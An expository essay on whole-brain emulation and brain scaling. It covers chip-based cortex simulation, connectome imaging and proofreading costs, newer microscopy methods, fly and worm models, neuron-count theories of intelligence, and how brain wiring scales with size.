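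Schöfmann and colleagues got much higher speeds by keeping the whole network in memory on the processor chips. They used Graphcore IPUs, machine-learning chips with 1,472 cores that each have their own small, fast memory. They simulated a standard model of one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million stored synapses, on four of these chips. The simulation ran 22.7 times faster than real time, slightly faster than the previous record of 20 times. The chips used about 13 nanojoules per synaptic event, more than 70,000 times the brain's estimated 0.17 picojoules.

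This approach is hard to extend to a whole brain. Each chip has only about 0.9 gigabytes of memory and held about 75 million synapses, so 100 trillion synapses would take 1.3 million chips. A whole-brain simulation would also run more slowly. Spreading the same network over eight chips instead of four lowered its speed to 15.6 times real time, because the extra communication took more time than the additional processors saved.

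Schöfmann and colleagues see learning as the most promising use for such a machine. At top speed, it can simulate a day of activity in about an hour, so researchers could follow changes in a small piece of cortex over days or weeks. The synapses in their test were fixed, but the chips store each one explicitly, so a program could change them as the network learned.

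## Obtaining the wiring and cell properties of a real brain

In the human-scale simulations, a program generated the synapses at random, guided by anatomy and brain scans. To copy a real brain, researchers would have to measure its connections and then work out how each cell and synapse behaves. Images of the tissue only partly show this behavior.

### Preserving and cutting the tissue

Researchers preserve an animal's brain by pumping fixative through its blood vessels as they kill the animal. They then remove the brain and stain it, usually with osmium or another heavy metal, so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. The chemicals have to soak in from the surface, and laboratories routinely get good results with pieces about 1 millimetre thick. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that cutting clean slices of this thickness gets harder as brains get larger. A human brain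 167 millimetres long would yield about 170 slices, up to 14 centimetres wide.

Well-preserved whole brains are the scarce resource at this step, because researchers would have to wait for a donor to die and then chemically fix the brain before its fine structure broke down. The largest human sample so far avoided this delay because it was removed during epilepsy surgery, but it was only a fragment.

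An electron microscope needs much thinner sections. In one method, a diamond knife cuts sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and the electron beam passes through each. In others, the microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, and a knife or an ion beam then removes a thin layer to expose the next surface. An ion beam can remove as little as 5 nanometres at a time, but the surface gradually becomes uneven and the operator has to flatten it again.

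Cutting a human brain into sections 30 nanometres thick would produce about 5.6 million sections, and the difficulty is cutting them without losses. An axon 10 centimetres long crosses 5 million images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If one image in a million were bad enough to break the trace, the trace of that axon would be in about six pieces.

### Imaging, tracing and proofreading

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between two cells at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, so researchers usually want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across. The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once and can reach 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, but they average 100 to 200 million per second over months of operation, including sample changes and downtime.

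A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres has 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at 10 nanometres. With 20 microscopes running at the higher rate, imaging would take

5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (20 × 2 × 10⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

At the lower rate it would take eight. Zanichelli and colleagues give a second estimate of 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, so even for a mouse the requirement is uncertain by at least a factor of two. Microscope time is scarce because each instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and only a few facilities have several fast ones.

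Software then aligns neighbouring images. Some methods leave only 0.06% of image pairs misaligned, but that is still about 30 pairs along a 1-millimetre axon that crosses 50,000 images. Next, neural networks group the voxels that belong to the same neuron. This segmentation needs clean images and a lot of computing. Segmenting the human fragment took thousands of Google's machine-learning chips.

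The networks sometimes break one neuron into several pieces or merge parts of different neurons. People have to find and correct these errors, and their time is the scarcest resource in the process. Tracing a fly neuron by hand took researchers an average of 11.2 hours. Automated segmentation and better editing tools cut this to about 19 minutes, and the complete fly brain took 33 person-years. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complex. Correcting just the local axon branches of one mouse pyramidal cell, the main type of large neuron in the cortex, takes about 40 hours. In the human fragment, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron.

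### What researchers have mapped and recorded

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring | Most neurons recorded at once, cell by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About ten connectomes | About half |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | A female brain and a male's entire central nervous system | A large part of the brain, but deep cells blur together |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Several whole brains imaged, proofreading unfinished | 70% to 80%, about once a second |
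| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain, with about 2% of its neurons proofread | About 1 million in the cortex, twice a second |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or about a millionth of the brain, with 104 of 16,000 cells proofread | About 100, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery |

A group from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish for about two hours, then imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expected the finished connectome in 2026. Combined with the recordings, it would give researchers the first dataset of both activity and wiring for nearly a whole vertebrate brain from the same individual.

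A programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 funds the mapping of pieces of mouse brain of up to 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% to 3% of the whole. One of its projects uses two 91-beam microscopes. Even if it succeeds, researchers will still need to scale up about 50-fold to map a whole mouse brain.

### Cost per neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron after adjusting for inflation. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. The cost has therefore fallen 165-fold in nearly four decades, halving about every five years.

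| Case | Cost per neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First worm connectome | $16,500 | $5 million |
| A fly-sized brain at recent costs | $100 | $14 million |
| A mouse brain, proofreading only | $1,000 | $70 billion |
| A mouse brain on a $1 billion budget | $14 | $1 billion |
| A human brain on a $100 billion budget | $1.16 | $100 billion |
| A human brain on a $1 billion budget | $0.01 | $1 billion |

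If the old trend continued, the cost would take more than 30 years to fall from $100 to $1. In a summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues project about $1 by 2030, which depends on automation lowering the cost faster than the trend. The historical costs are also for small animals, whose neurons are easier to trace than a mammal's.

The most detailed estimate for a mouse comes from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. According to Schons, the 2023 estimate put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, so proofreading would account for at least 96% of the cost. The whole project could take 17 years.

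Wellcome's proofreading estimate works out to $100 to $300 per neuron for the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, well below the $1,000 that Schons gives for rodents. The mix of cells could explain the difference. About 52 million of the mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most are tiny, and the $1,000 figure probably reflects large cortical cells. At $1,000 each, the 8.6 million neurons in the neocortex would cost $8.6 billion to proofread, which is within Wellcome's range for the whole brain.

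Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could be completed in about five years for $100 million, partly because of PATHFINDER, a Google AI system that checks whether a proposed neuron has a plausible shape. Google's researchers reported in a preprint that it raised proofreading throughput 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If those are hours of human work, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at the $10 an hour that outsourced proofreaders cost. Without the 84-fold gain, it would cost $6.3 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range.

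The proofreading part of Schons's estimate is therefore plausible if the preprint's result holds up on other data. But proofreading would leave only $26 million of the $100 million for everything else, and Wellcome expected electron microscopy alone to cost at least $200 million. A $100 million project would need much cheaper light microscopes, and PATHFINDER would have to work as well on their images as on the electron microscope images used to test it. Later in the essay, Schons puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions", which fits these numbers better.

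### Scanning and proofreading a human brain

A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres has 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels at 10 nanometres, 2,400 times as many as a mouse brain. At 100 million voxels per second, imaging it would take

1.2 × 10²¹ ÷ 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹³ seconds, or about 380,000 microscope-years

To finish in ten years, a project would need 38,000 microscopes at this rate or 19,000 at twice the rate, so 30,000 is a reasonable round figure. Buying 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion. Multiplying Wellcome's imaging estimate by 2,400 gives $480 billion to $720 billion, including the cost of running them. Zanichelli and colleagues put the hourly cost of such instruments at $1,000 to $5,000, which would bring the total to at least $2.6 trillion, though a project this large would presumably pay less per hour than a laboratory with one machine.

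At 2 bytes per voxel, the images would take up 2.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), with a range of 2 to 2.8 for brains of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. Imaging the human fragment produced 1.4 petabytes, which scales up to 1.6 zettabytes for a whole brain. According to one forecast, the world's digital storage would total about 16 zettabytes in 2025.

Data volume is still the easiest of these problems to reduce. One compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without making neurons harder to trace, which would reduce the total to 16 to 22 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousandth of a zettabyte). Moving the data is also feasible. Over ten years, the microscopes would produce an average of 61 terabits per second before compression, and Google has built data-centre networks that carry 13,000 terabits per second.

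Proofreading is far harder. At the human fragment's rate of 3.5 hours per neuron and 2,000 hours per working year, it would take

86 billion × 3.5 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 150 million working years

Finishing in ten years would take 15 million full-time proofreaders, who would cost $3 trillion at $10 an hour.

The real figure could be higher. The fragment was a slab only 0.17 millimetres thick, so its edges cut off most of the long axons that a proofreader of a whole brain would have to follow. On the other hand, most human neurons are small cerebellar cells. If each of the 16 billion cortical neurons took 40 hours, as in the mouse, and each of the other 70 billion took 20 minutes, as in the fly, the total would be about 330 million working years, nearly all of it spent on the cortex.

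### How newer methods would change the numbers

Only electron microscopy followed by human proofreading has produced complete connectomes. The alternatives could greatly reduce the resources needed to map a human brain, but researchers have tested them only on much smaller samples or at resolutions too coarse to show synapses.

| Method | Effect on the human calculation | Largest relevant demonstration |
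|---|---|---|
| Automated proofreading | 150 million working years becomes 1.8 million | Part of a mouse brain; an 84-fold gain reported in a preprint |
| Expansion microscopy | About 90,000 ordinary light microscopes for ten years, or far fewer fast ones | 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex at synaptic resolution |
| Protein barcodes | Fewer tracing errors, and neurons can be matched across gaps | 0.01 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus |
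| X-ray imaging | A whole brain in about 2.3 years, but without visible synapses | Whole brains at the resolution of cells; synapses only in small samples |

Even after an 84-fold gain in proofreading efficiency, proofreading a human brain in ten years would take 180,000 people. PATHFINDER's reported rate per cubic micrometre implies about 8.9 million working years, or 890,000 people over the same ten years. Automation would have to improve by at least another factor of 100 before proofreading stopped dominating the plan.

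Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve finer detail. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly. Light microscopes can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres, but after a 16-fold expansion, features that were 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart. In 2025, Tavakoli and colleagues used this approach, which they call LICONN, to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as with electron microscopy.

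LICONN took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, so one microscope would need about 890,000 years to image a human brain. One much faster light microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000 and records 946 million voxels per second. It has imaged whole expanded mouse brains in a day per colour, though not sharply enough to trace every neuron. If it could run at that speed with LICONN's voxel size, about 1,650 of them could image a human brain in ten years and would cost roughly $300 million to $400 million to buy. This would cut the cost of the microscopes at least 35-fold, but nobody has combined that speed with that resolution.

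The tissue would also become hard to handle. A 16-fold expansion in each direction multiplies the volume by 4,096, so a human brain would swell to about 5 cubic metres. A section 14 centimetres wide would become more than 2 metres wide, and technicians would have to cut it up and keep track of the pieces.

Barcoding makes neurons easier to tell apart. In PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, viruses deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a different combination. Antibodies then reveal the combination in expanded tissue. PRISM made automatic tracing eight times more accurate and matched fragments of neurons across gaps of hundreds of micrometres, so losing a section would disrupt tracing much less.

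The barcodes don't have to be unique across the brain, as long as connected neurons rarely share one. Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, combinations. If each neuron connects to 4,000 others and all barcodes are equally likely, about 1.5% of neurons would share a barcode with a partner, or 1.2 billion in a brain of 80 billion. With 25 proteins, the number falls to about 10 million. Delivering the genes for these proteins is a bigger problem than the number of barcodes. A neuron that doesn't receive the genes has no barcode, and Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells when injected into the blood.

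X-rays pass through thicker tissue than electrons do, so the tissue needs fewer cuts. SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons (large facilities that produce intense X-rays), has reached an imaging speed of 1 cubic millimetre per minute and plans to map a whole human brain. But its voxels are 300 nanometres across, 27,000 times the volume of a 10-nanometre voxel, so the map would show cells and long-range bundles of axons. Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small, specially prepared samples.

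### What the wiring leaves out

Electron microscopy shows a synapse's location and size but reveals little about which chemical the synapse releases, which receptors bind it, or which ion channels determine how readily the cell fires. Gap junctions, which connect some neurons electrically, are about 2 nanometres wide, and some of them are missing from many connectomes. Neuromodulators can also act on cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them.

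Experiments on the worm show that these omissions matter. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often did not travel as the researchers would have predicted from the wiring, partly because neurons released chemicals outside synapses. Researchers have identified 461 pairings between the worm's signalling peptides and their receptors, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that included them.

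Nobody has emulated the worm, although its wiring has been available for 40 years. Critics of brain emulation often point this out, and it is a fair objection to the idea that wiring is enough. It doesn't show that emulation is impossible, because activity data for the worm are scarce too. The data are hard to collect because, as Schons explains, a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

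The best worm model so far is BAAIWorm, from 2024. It simulates 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in detail and connects them to a virtual body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the zigzag path of a worm moving towards food. However, its builders adjusted the synapses until the network's activity matched recordings. Many different synapse settings can produce the same activity, so the match doesn't show that the synapses are right.

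Variation between individuals adds another difficulty. In worms of the same age and sex, 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ, although mostly the same neurons touch each other. A model that combines one animal's wiring with another's activity may therefore represent a brain that never existed. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals in this way and to be generic rather than copies of a particular individual.

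### How much wiring can predict

Some of the missing properties may be inferable from anatomy. In *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021), Holler and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. Synaptic strength increased roughly linearly with synapse size. A connectome could therefore provide estimates of synaptic strength as well as a list of connections. But the experiment covered only one type of connection between pyramidal cells, and the relationship may differ for other types.

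The strongest evidence that wiring can predict activity comes from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024) modelled more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses in three steps:

1. They treated each neuron as a point neuron with the same basic electrical properties.
2. They set the strength of each connection in proportion to its number of synapses, and used the neuron's predicted transmitter to decide whether it excited or inhibited its targets.
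3. They adjusted a single number, which scaled all the synapses at once, until activating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second drove a feeding motor neuron to about 80% of its maximum rate.

The model then predicted which neurons would respond to different tastes or to movement of the antennae, and which ones the fly needed for feeding or grooming. Shiu and colleagues compared these predictions with recordings from real flies and with experiments that silenced or activated particular neurons. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct. Such accuracy from a model with only one adjusted number suggests that wiring determines much of what these circuits do.

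The tests covered only two well-studied behaviours, so the result doesn't extend to the whole fly. Feeding, one of the two, also supplied the data used to adjust the model. Neurons in the model are silent until something activates them, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also has no gap junctions, represents dopamine as an ordinary excitatory signal, and can't learn. Philip Shiu is a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so the report's favourable account of the model isn't independent.

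Other models suggest that wiring data are most useful when researchers also know what a circuit is for. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown cell properties on film clips until the network could detect motion. Its neurons developed the same preferences for direction and brightness as those in real flies, but this result depended heavily on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit. A simple model of about 3,000 larval zebrafish neurons, which control eye position, correctly predicted how strongly different groups of cells responded in 20 other fish. Both circuits have a clear, known task, but most of the mouse or human cortex does not.

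### The limits of recording

Researchers have to measure a cell's behaviour in a living brain wherever wiring can't predict it. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues say the main barrier to better models is the shortage of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms.

The obstacle to recording activity across a whole brain varies by animal. In flies, air-filled breathing tubes scatter the light inside the brain. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, but most whole-brain recordings take only one to four images a second, about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. One group recorded voltage in 25,000 to 33,000 zebrafish neurons more than 200 times a second, but only in one fish. In mice, light can image single cells clearly only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres. Nobody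 has a realistic way to record all 70 million neurons in the mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect that to change in the foreseeable future.

The human brain is even harder to record. Optical recording requires inserting genes and opening the skull, which surgeons can't do to patients, so human data come from electrodes that sample a few hundred cells at most.

More recordings of the same kind may not be enough. One group trained neural networks to predict worm activity from recordings of 284 animals, without using the wiring. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds, and extending that to around two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms.

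Stimulating neurons is more informative than watching them because it shows which cells affect which others. A connectome can make such experiments much more efficient by narrowing down which pairs to test. The fly brain has almost 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01% of them, or about 2 million, share a synapse. Testing only those pairs would miss chemical signals that bypass synapses.

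For mammals, the plan is to use small animals and well-studied pieces of mouse cortex to learn how a cell's shape, connections and proteins determine its behavior, then apply those rules to infer how each cell behaves. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Nobody yet knows how many proteins researchers would need to label. If they need hundreds per cell, the cost and data volume of a human scan would rise accordingly. There is also separate disagreement about how much detail an emulation needs.

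### Flies in virtual bodies

The 91% accuracy of Shiu and colleagues' fly brain model comes from comparisons with real neurons and flies. The model had no body in those tests, so the figure does not measure how well the same network would walk or fly. Claims of an "embodied" fly emulation, with a brain model controlling a simulated body, attracted attention in 2026, but they go beyond the published measurements.

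Realistic movement is also weak evidence that a brain model works. The virtual fly built by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) has 67 body segments and copies the walking and flight of real flies, including rapid turns. Its controller is an artificial neural network with no fly wiring, trained by trial and error and by imitation. NeuroMechFly, another virtual fly, has used Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model to follow a second fly, but relatively simple controllers move its body. If a connectome model sends a command such as "walk" or "turn left" to a trained controller, most of the lifelike movement may come from the controller.

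A better test would scramble the connectome while keeping the body and its controllers fixed. If the simulated fly still behaved normally, that would suggest the wiring contributes little to its behavior. Researchers could then compare the intact model with real flies in situations not used to tune it, and check whether silencing a given neuron changed the behavior of both in the same way.

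## Which assumptions about scaling up are disputed

Nobody has built a brain-sized system that does what a brain does, so every plan for one extrapolates from something smaller. These extrapolations usually rely on some of the same five assumptions, and an assumption that is safe for one approach can be badly wrong for another.

| Assumption | Living tissue | Neuromorphic chips | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
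| More neurons bring more ability | Untested in a dish | Only with training to match | Not needed, because the original brain already works |
| Point neurons are good enough | Not needed, because the cells are real | Probably safe | Disputed |
| Wiring grows in proportion to cells | Wrong for long axons | Safe for memory, risky for links | Safe for memory, risky for links |
| Joined modules act as one larger brain | Unproven | Holds if spikes arrive on time | Holds if the map includes the links |
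| Size is enough without development, a body or experience | Wrong so far | Wrong, but training can replace development | A copy inherits development and experience, but still needs input |

### Neuron counts and ability

Companies often describe a machine's size by naming an animal with about as many neurons, such as an owl for Hala Point or a frog for the rack in Singapore. This encourages people to expect the machine to have the animal's abilities as well. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, reason similarly when they attribute the limits of organoids partly to their having about 100,000 cells, compared with 100 billion in a human brain.

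The scientific case for counting neurons comes largely from Herculano-Houzel, who argues that the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, or in the equivalent part of a bird's brain, predicts cognitive ability better than brain size does. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) lists counts made with her method.

| Animal | Brain mass | Cortical neurons |
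|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Giraffe | 700 g | 1.7 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion |

Ranked by number of cortical neurons, humans come first by a wide margin and chimpanzees second, which fits most people's intuitions much better than a ranking by mass. Animals with equally heavy cortices can have very different counts. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla* reports 1.7 billion cortical neurons in the giraffe and estimates 8.9 billion in the gorilla, whose cortex weighs about the same. The paper suggests that the two species differ greatly in ability as a result, but calls this speculation.

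Whales are the hardest case for the theory that neuron count determines ability. According to *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, the long-finned pilot whale has twice as many neocortical neurons as a human, so the theory implies it should be cleverer than any other species studied, including us. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict only about 3 billion cortical neurons for a closely related pilot whale.

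Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested their prediction method by counting the neurons in half the brain of a minke whale and doubling the result, which gave 3.2 billion in the cortex. An earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion by counting cells under a microscope in small frames on thin sections. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher estimate to sparse sampling, because the earlier study used only 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

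Sparse sampling probably doesn't fully explain the fourfold excess. A random sample of 215 neurons has a counting error of only about 7%, and even the densest block of cortex in the new study had less than twice the average density. The new method could have undercounted if its antibody failed to mark some neurons, but the same antibody found about as many cerebellar neurons as expected. The lower count is more likely to be right because it also fits the pattern in dozens of other mammals. The researchers preserved the other half of the brain, and an independent laboratory could settle which count is right by sampling it much more densely under a microscope.

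*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that young ravens performed much like adult apes in tests of quantity, cause and effect, and social understanding. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, counted about 1.2 billion neurons in the raven's equivalent of the cortex. That is a lot for such a small brain, but only about a fifth as many as in a chimpanzee's cortex. Neuron count therefore helps explain why ravens are clever for their size, but not why they perform much like apes.

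The theory also assumes that neurons in different species are equally capable. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues point out that a minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter and less branched dendrites than a giraffe's, so each neuron may combine less information. Ability is also hard to rank, and *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* argues that no species can meaningfully be called uniformly more intelligent than another.

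Even if neuron count does correlate with cognitive ability across species, the evidence comes from animals whose brains grew in bodies and had working connections, so it doesn't show what happens when someone adds neurons to a dish or a chip. An elephant has 251 billion neurons in its cerebellum, about three times as many as the 86 billion in a whole human brain, but it is not three times as intelligent as a person. In Herculano-Houzel's theory, only the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex predict ability, which implies that matching all 86 billion is the wrong target.

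Researchers could test the assumption directly by training cultures or spiking networks of several sizes on the same task, with the same feedback and the same number of electrodes per neuron. If scores stopped rising as the networks grew, something other than neuron count would be the limit.

### How much detail a neuron needs

All three human-scale simulations and most neuromorphic chips use point neurons. This choice greatly affects the computing power required. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated the operations per second needed to emulate a human brain in real time at different levels of detail.

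| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking network | Spikes and synapses of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in the parts of each cell | 10²² |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules as well | 10²⁵ |
| Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene activity as well | 10²⁶ |
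| States of protein complexes | How proteins join together | 10²⁷ |
| Distribution of complexes | Where these complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ |

The part of LineShine that ran CerebroSim has a peak speed of about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is enough in theory to simulate a spiking network. Simulating electrophysiology would need about 4,500 machines of that speed, and the last level in the table would need 450 billion. Memory and communication limits would make the real requirements higher.

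Experts disagree about which level of detail is necessary. In an informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap, most participants chose something between a spiking network and the metabolome, which differ by a factor of ten million in the computing power they require. Zanichelli and colleagues still consider the question unresolved. They list glial cells, hormones, ion concentrations and the diffusion of signalling molecules among the features that might matter.

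The best-known evidence against point neurons comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021). They simulated a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex in detail, sent random spikes to its synapses and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. An accurate network needed five to eight layers.

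Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let current through only when the transmitter glutamate binds to them and the nearby membrane is already excited. Neighbouring synapses can therefore strengthen each other's effects. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. A point neuron can't reproduce this interaction between neighbouring synapses, because all its inputs arrive at the same place.

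However, the number of layers needed depends partly on the kind of network used to imitate the cell. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2023) designed a model with internal memories that fade slowly, somewhat like those of a real cell. It matched the same pyramidal cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable parameters, while the deep networks had needed millions.

This difference would have a large effect on the cost of a whole cortex. Suppose each of its 16 billion neurons has a stand-in that updates every millisecond and performs two operations per parameter. With 5 million parameters each, the total is

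16 billion × 5 million × 2 × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second

With 10,000 parameters each, the estimate falls to 3.2 × 10¹⁷, below the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. Biologically complicated cells may therefore take fairly little computation to imitate once someone finds the right equations.

A more basic reply is that a simulation may not have to mimic a neuron exactly to reproduce what it contributes to its circuit. Beniaguev and colleagues tested their networks on random inputs, including many patterns the cell might never receive in a living brain. Real synapses also fail so often that a circuit probably can't depend on every cell responding exactly right every time. Shiu and colleagues' fly model supports this reply, because 91% of its tested predictions were correct even though it used nearly identical point neurons.

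The fly result doesn't settle the question for mammals, whose cortical pyramidal cells are much larger than fly neurons. The timing of individual spikes may also matter more for learning than for the feeding and grooming tested in the fly, because many forms of plasticity depend on spike timing.

Point neurons are probably a safe simplification for a neuromorphic designer. If a pyramidal cell is equivalent to a small network of simple units, the designer can use more simple units. But someone emulating a particular brain would have to know how a cell responds before replacing it with a small network, and the connectome alone doesn't provide this.

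Researchers could fairly compare point neurons with branching cells by modeling a piece of mouse cortex for which they have both a connectome and recordings. They would build one model with each type of neuron, give both the same wiring, and tune both on the same recordings. They would then test how well each model predicted new activity, including what happened when they silenced particular cells. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish larvae and flies, where it is easier to collect detailed data from a single animal and find out which features improve a model.

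### Why wiring outgrows cells

Anyone who sizes a machine by dividing the brain's neurons by the capacity of one module assumes that the cost of wiring per neuron stays the same. In mammals it generally rises. The cortex consists of grey matter, which contains cell bodies, dendrites and local connections, and white matter, which contains long axons. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, compared mammals of very different sizes and found that white matter volume W grows with grey matter volume G as

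W ∝ G^1.23

With 1,000 times as much grey matter, a brain would have 1,000^1.23, or about 4,900 times as much white matter.

The exponent follows from simple geometry. Suppose that each square millimetre of cortex sends out the same number of long axons, all equally thick. The surface area is G/T, where T is the thickness of the cortex, so the number of axons is proportional to G/T. Their average length grows with the width of the brain, or G^(1/3). Multiplying these gives

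W ∝ G^(4/3) / T

Thickness increases slowly, roughly as G^0.10, and 1.33 − 0.10 = 1.23.

Other datasets give slightly different exponents. *The Scaling of White Matter to Gray Matter in Cerebellum and Neocortex* (Bush and Allman, 2003) measured 45 species. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) used MRI scans of 201 animals.

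| Source | Tissue | Exponent | Increase in white matter for 1,000 times the grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sejnowski | Cerebral cortex | 1.23 | 4,900-fold |
| Bush and Allman | Neocortex | 1.28 | 6,900-fold |
| Bush and Allman | Cerebellum | 1.13 | 2,500-fold |
| Puxeddu and colleagues | Whole brain | 1.16 | 3,000-fold |

Puxeddu and colleagues describe their exponent as close to 4/3, but their fitted value was 1.16. For a 1,000-fold scale-up, an exponent of 4/3 would give a 10,000-fold increase, compared with about 3,000-fold for the fitted value.

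These exponents are all greater than one, but they compare volumes, whereas someone building a larger system would measure its size by the number of neurons. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) reports that white matter volume grows as the 1.08 power of neuron number in primates and the 2.01 power in rodents. With 1,000 times as many neurons, a primate would therefore have 1,700 times as much white matter, and a rodent about a million times as much.

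Both are extrapolations, since the neuron counts in the data cover only a 22-fold range for rodents and a 65-fold range for primates. The primate exponent is also uncertain enough to allow strictly proportional growth. Still, the comparison suggests that how much space wiring takes up depends a great deal on the design. As the cortex gains neurons, axons become thicker in rodents, but in primates their average thickness hardly changes and a smaller share of neurons seems to send axons through the white matter.

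Mota, Dos Santos and colleagues (2019), in *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species*, reject the idea of a universal law. They argue that the ratio of white to grey matter follows from how the cortex folds, and that brains don't minimise wiring. The figure of 4,900 therefore describes mammals on average and isn't a physical limit for engineers.

### Delays and local connections

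Longer axons also take longer to carry a signal. Thicker axons are faster, and in those with a fatty insulating layer, speed is roughly proportional to diameter. If a brain became ten times as wide, an insulated axon crossing it would have to be about ten times as thick to keep the same delay. With ten times the length and about 100 times the cross-section, it would take up about 1,000 times the volume.

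*Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* explains that most axons have similar diameters across species, while a small minority are thicker in larger brains. The faster conduction of these thicker axons doesn't fully make up for the longer distance between the hemispheres. Ventura-Antunes and colleagues estimate from their scaling rules that the time to cross the white matter grows as the 0.19 power of neuron number in primates and the 0.54 power in rodents. With 1,000 times as many neurons, delays would be about 4 times longer in a primate and 42 times longer in a rodent.

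Separating grey from white matter may itself help limit delays. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* calculates the best arrangement for a network in which each neuron has about 10,000 connections and wires are about a micrometre thick. It predicts a cortex about 1 millimetre thick, which is reasonably close to the human cortex's 2.5 millimetres for such a simple model.

Keeping most connections short saves time and space. In the human brain, 100 trillion synapses could join at most about one in 74 million of the possible pairs of neurons. *Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* measured how quickly connections become rarer with distance in mice, marmosets and macaques. According to its fitted line, a brain with 1,000 times as much grey matter would have connections that typically reach about 4.9 times as far. The brain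 would be about ten times wider, so its connections would reach only about half as far relative to its size. The line is fitted to only three species, but it agrees with the other evidence that larger brains are more locally connected.

Wiring is a serious problem for anyone growing neural tissue. The axons between joined organoids carry spikes at about 0.65 millimetres per millisecond, so a signal would take more than 150 milliseconds to travel 10 centimetres. A builder would need long, insulated axons and room for them among the channels that carry oxygen.

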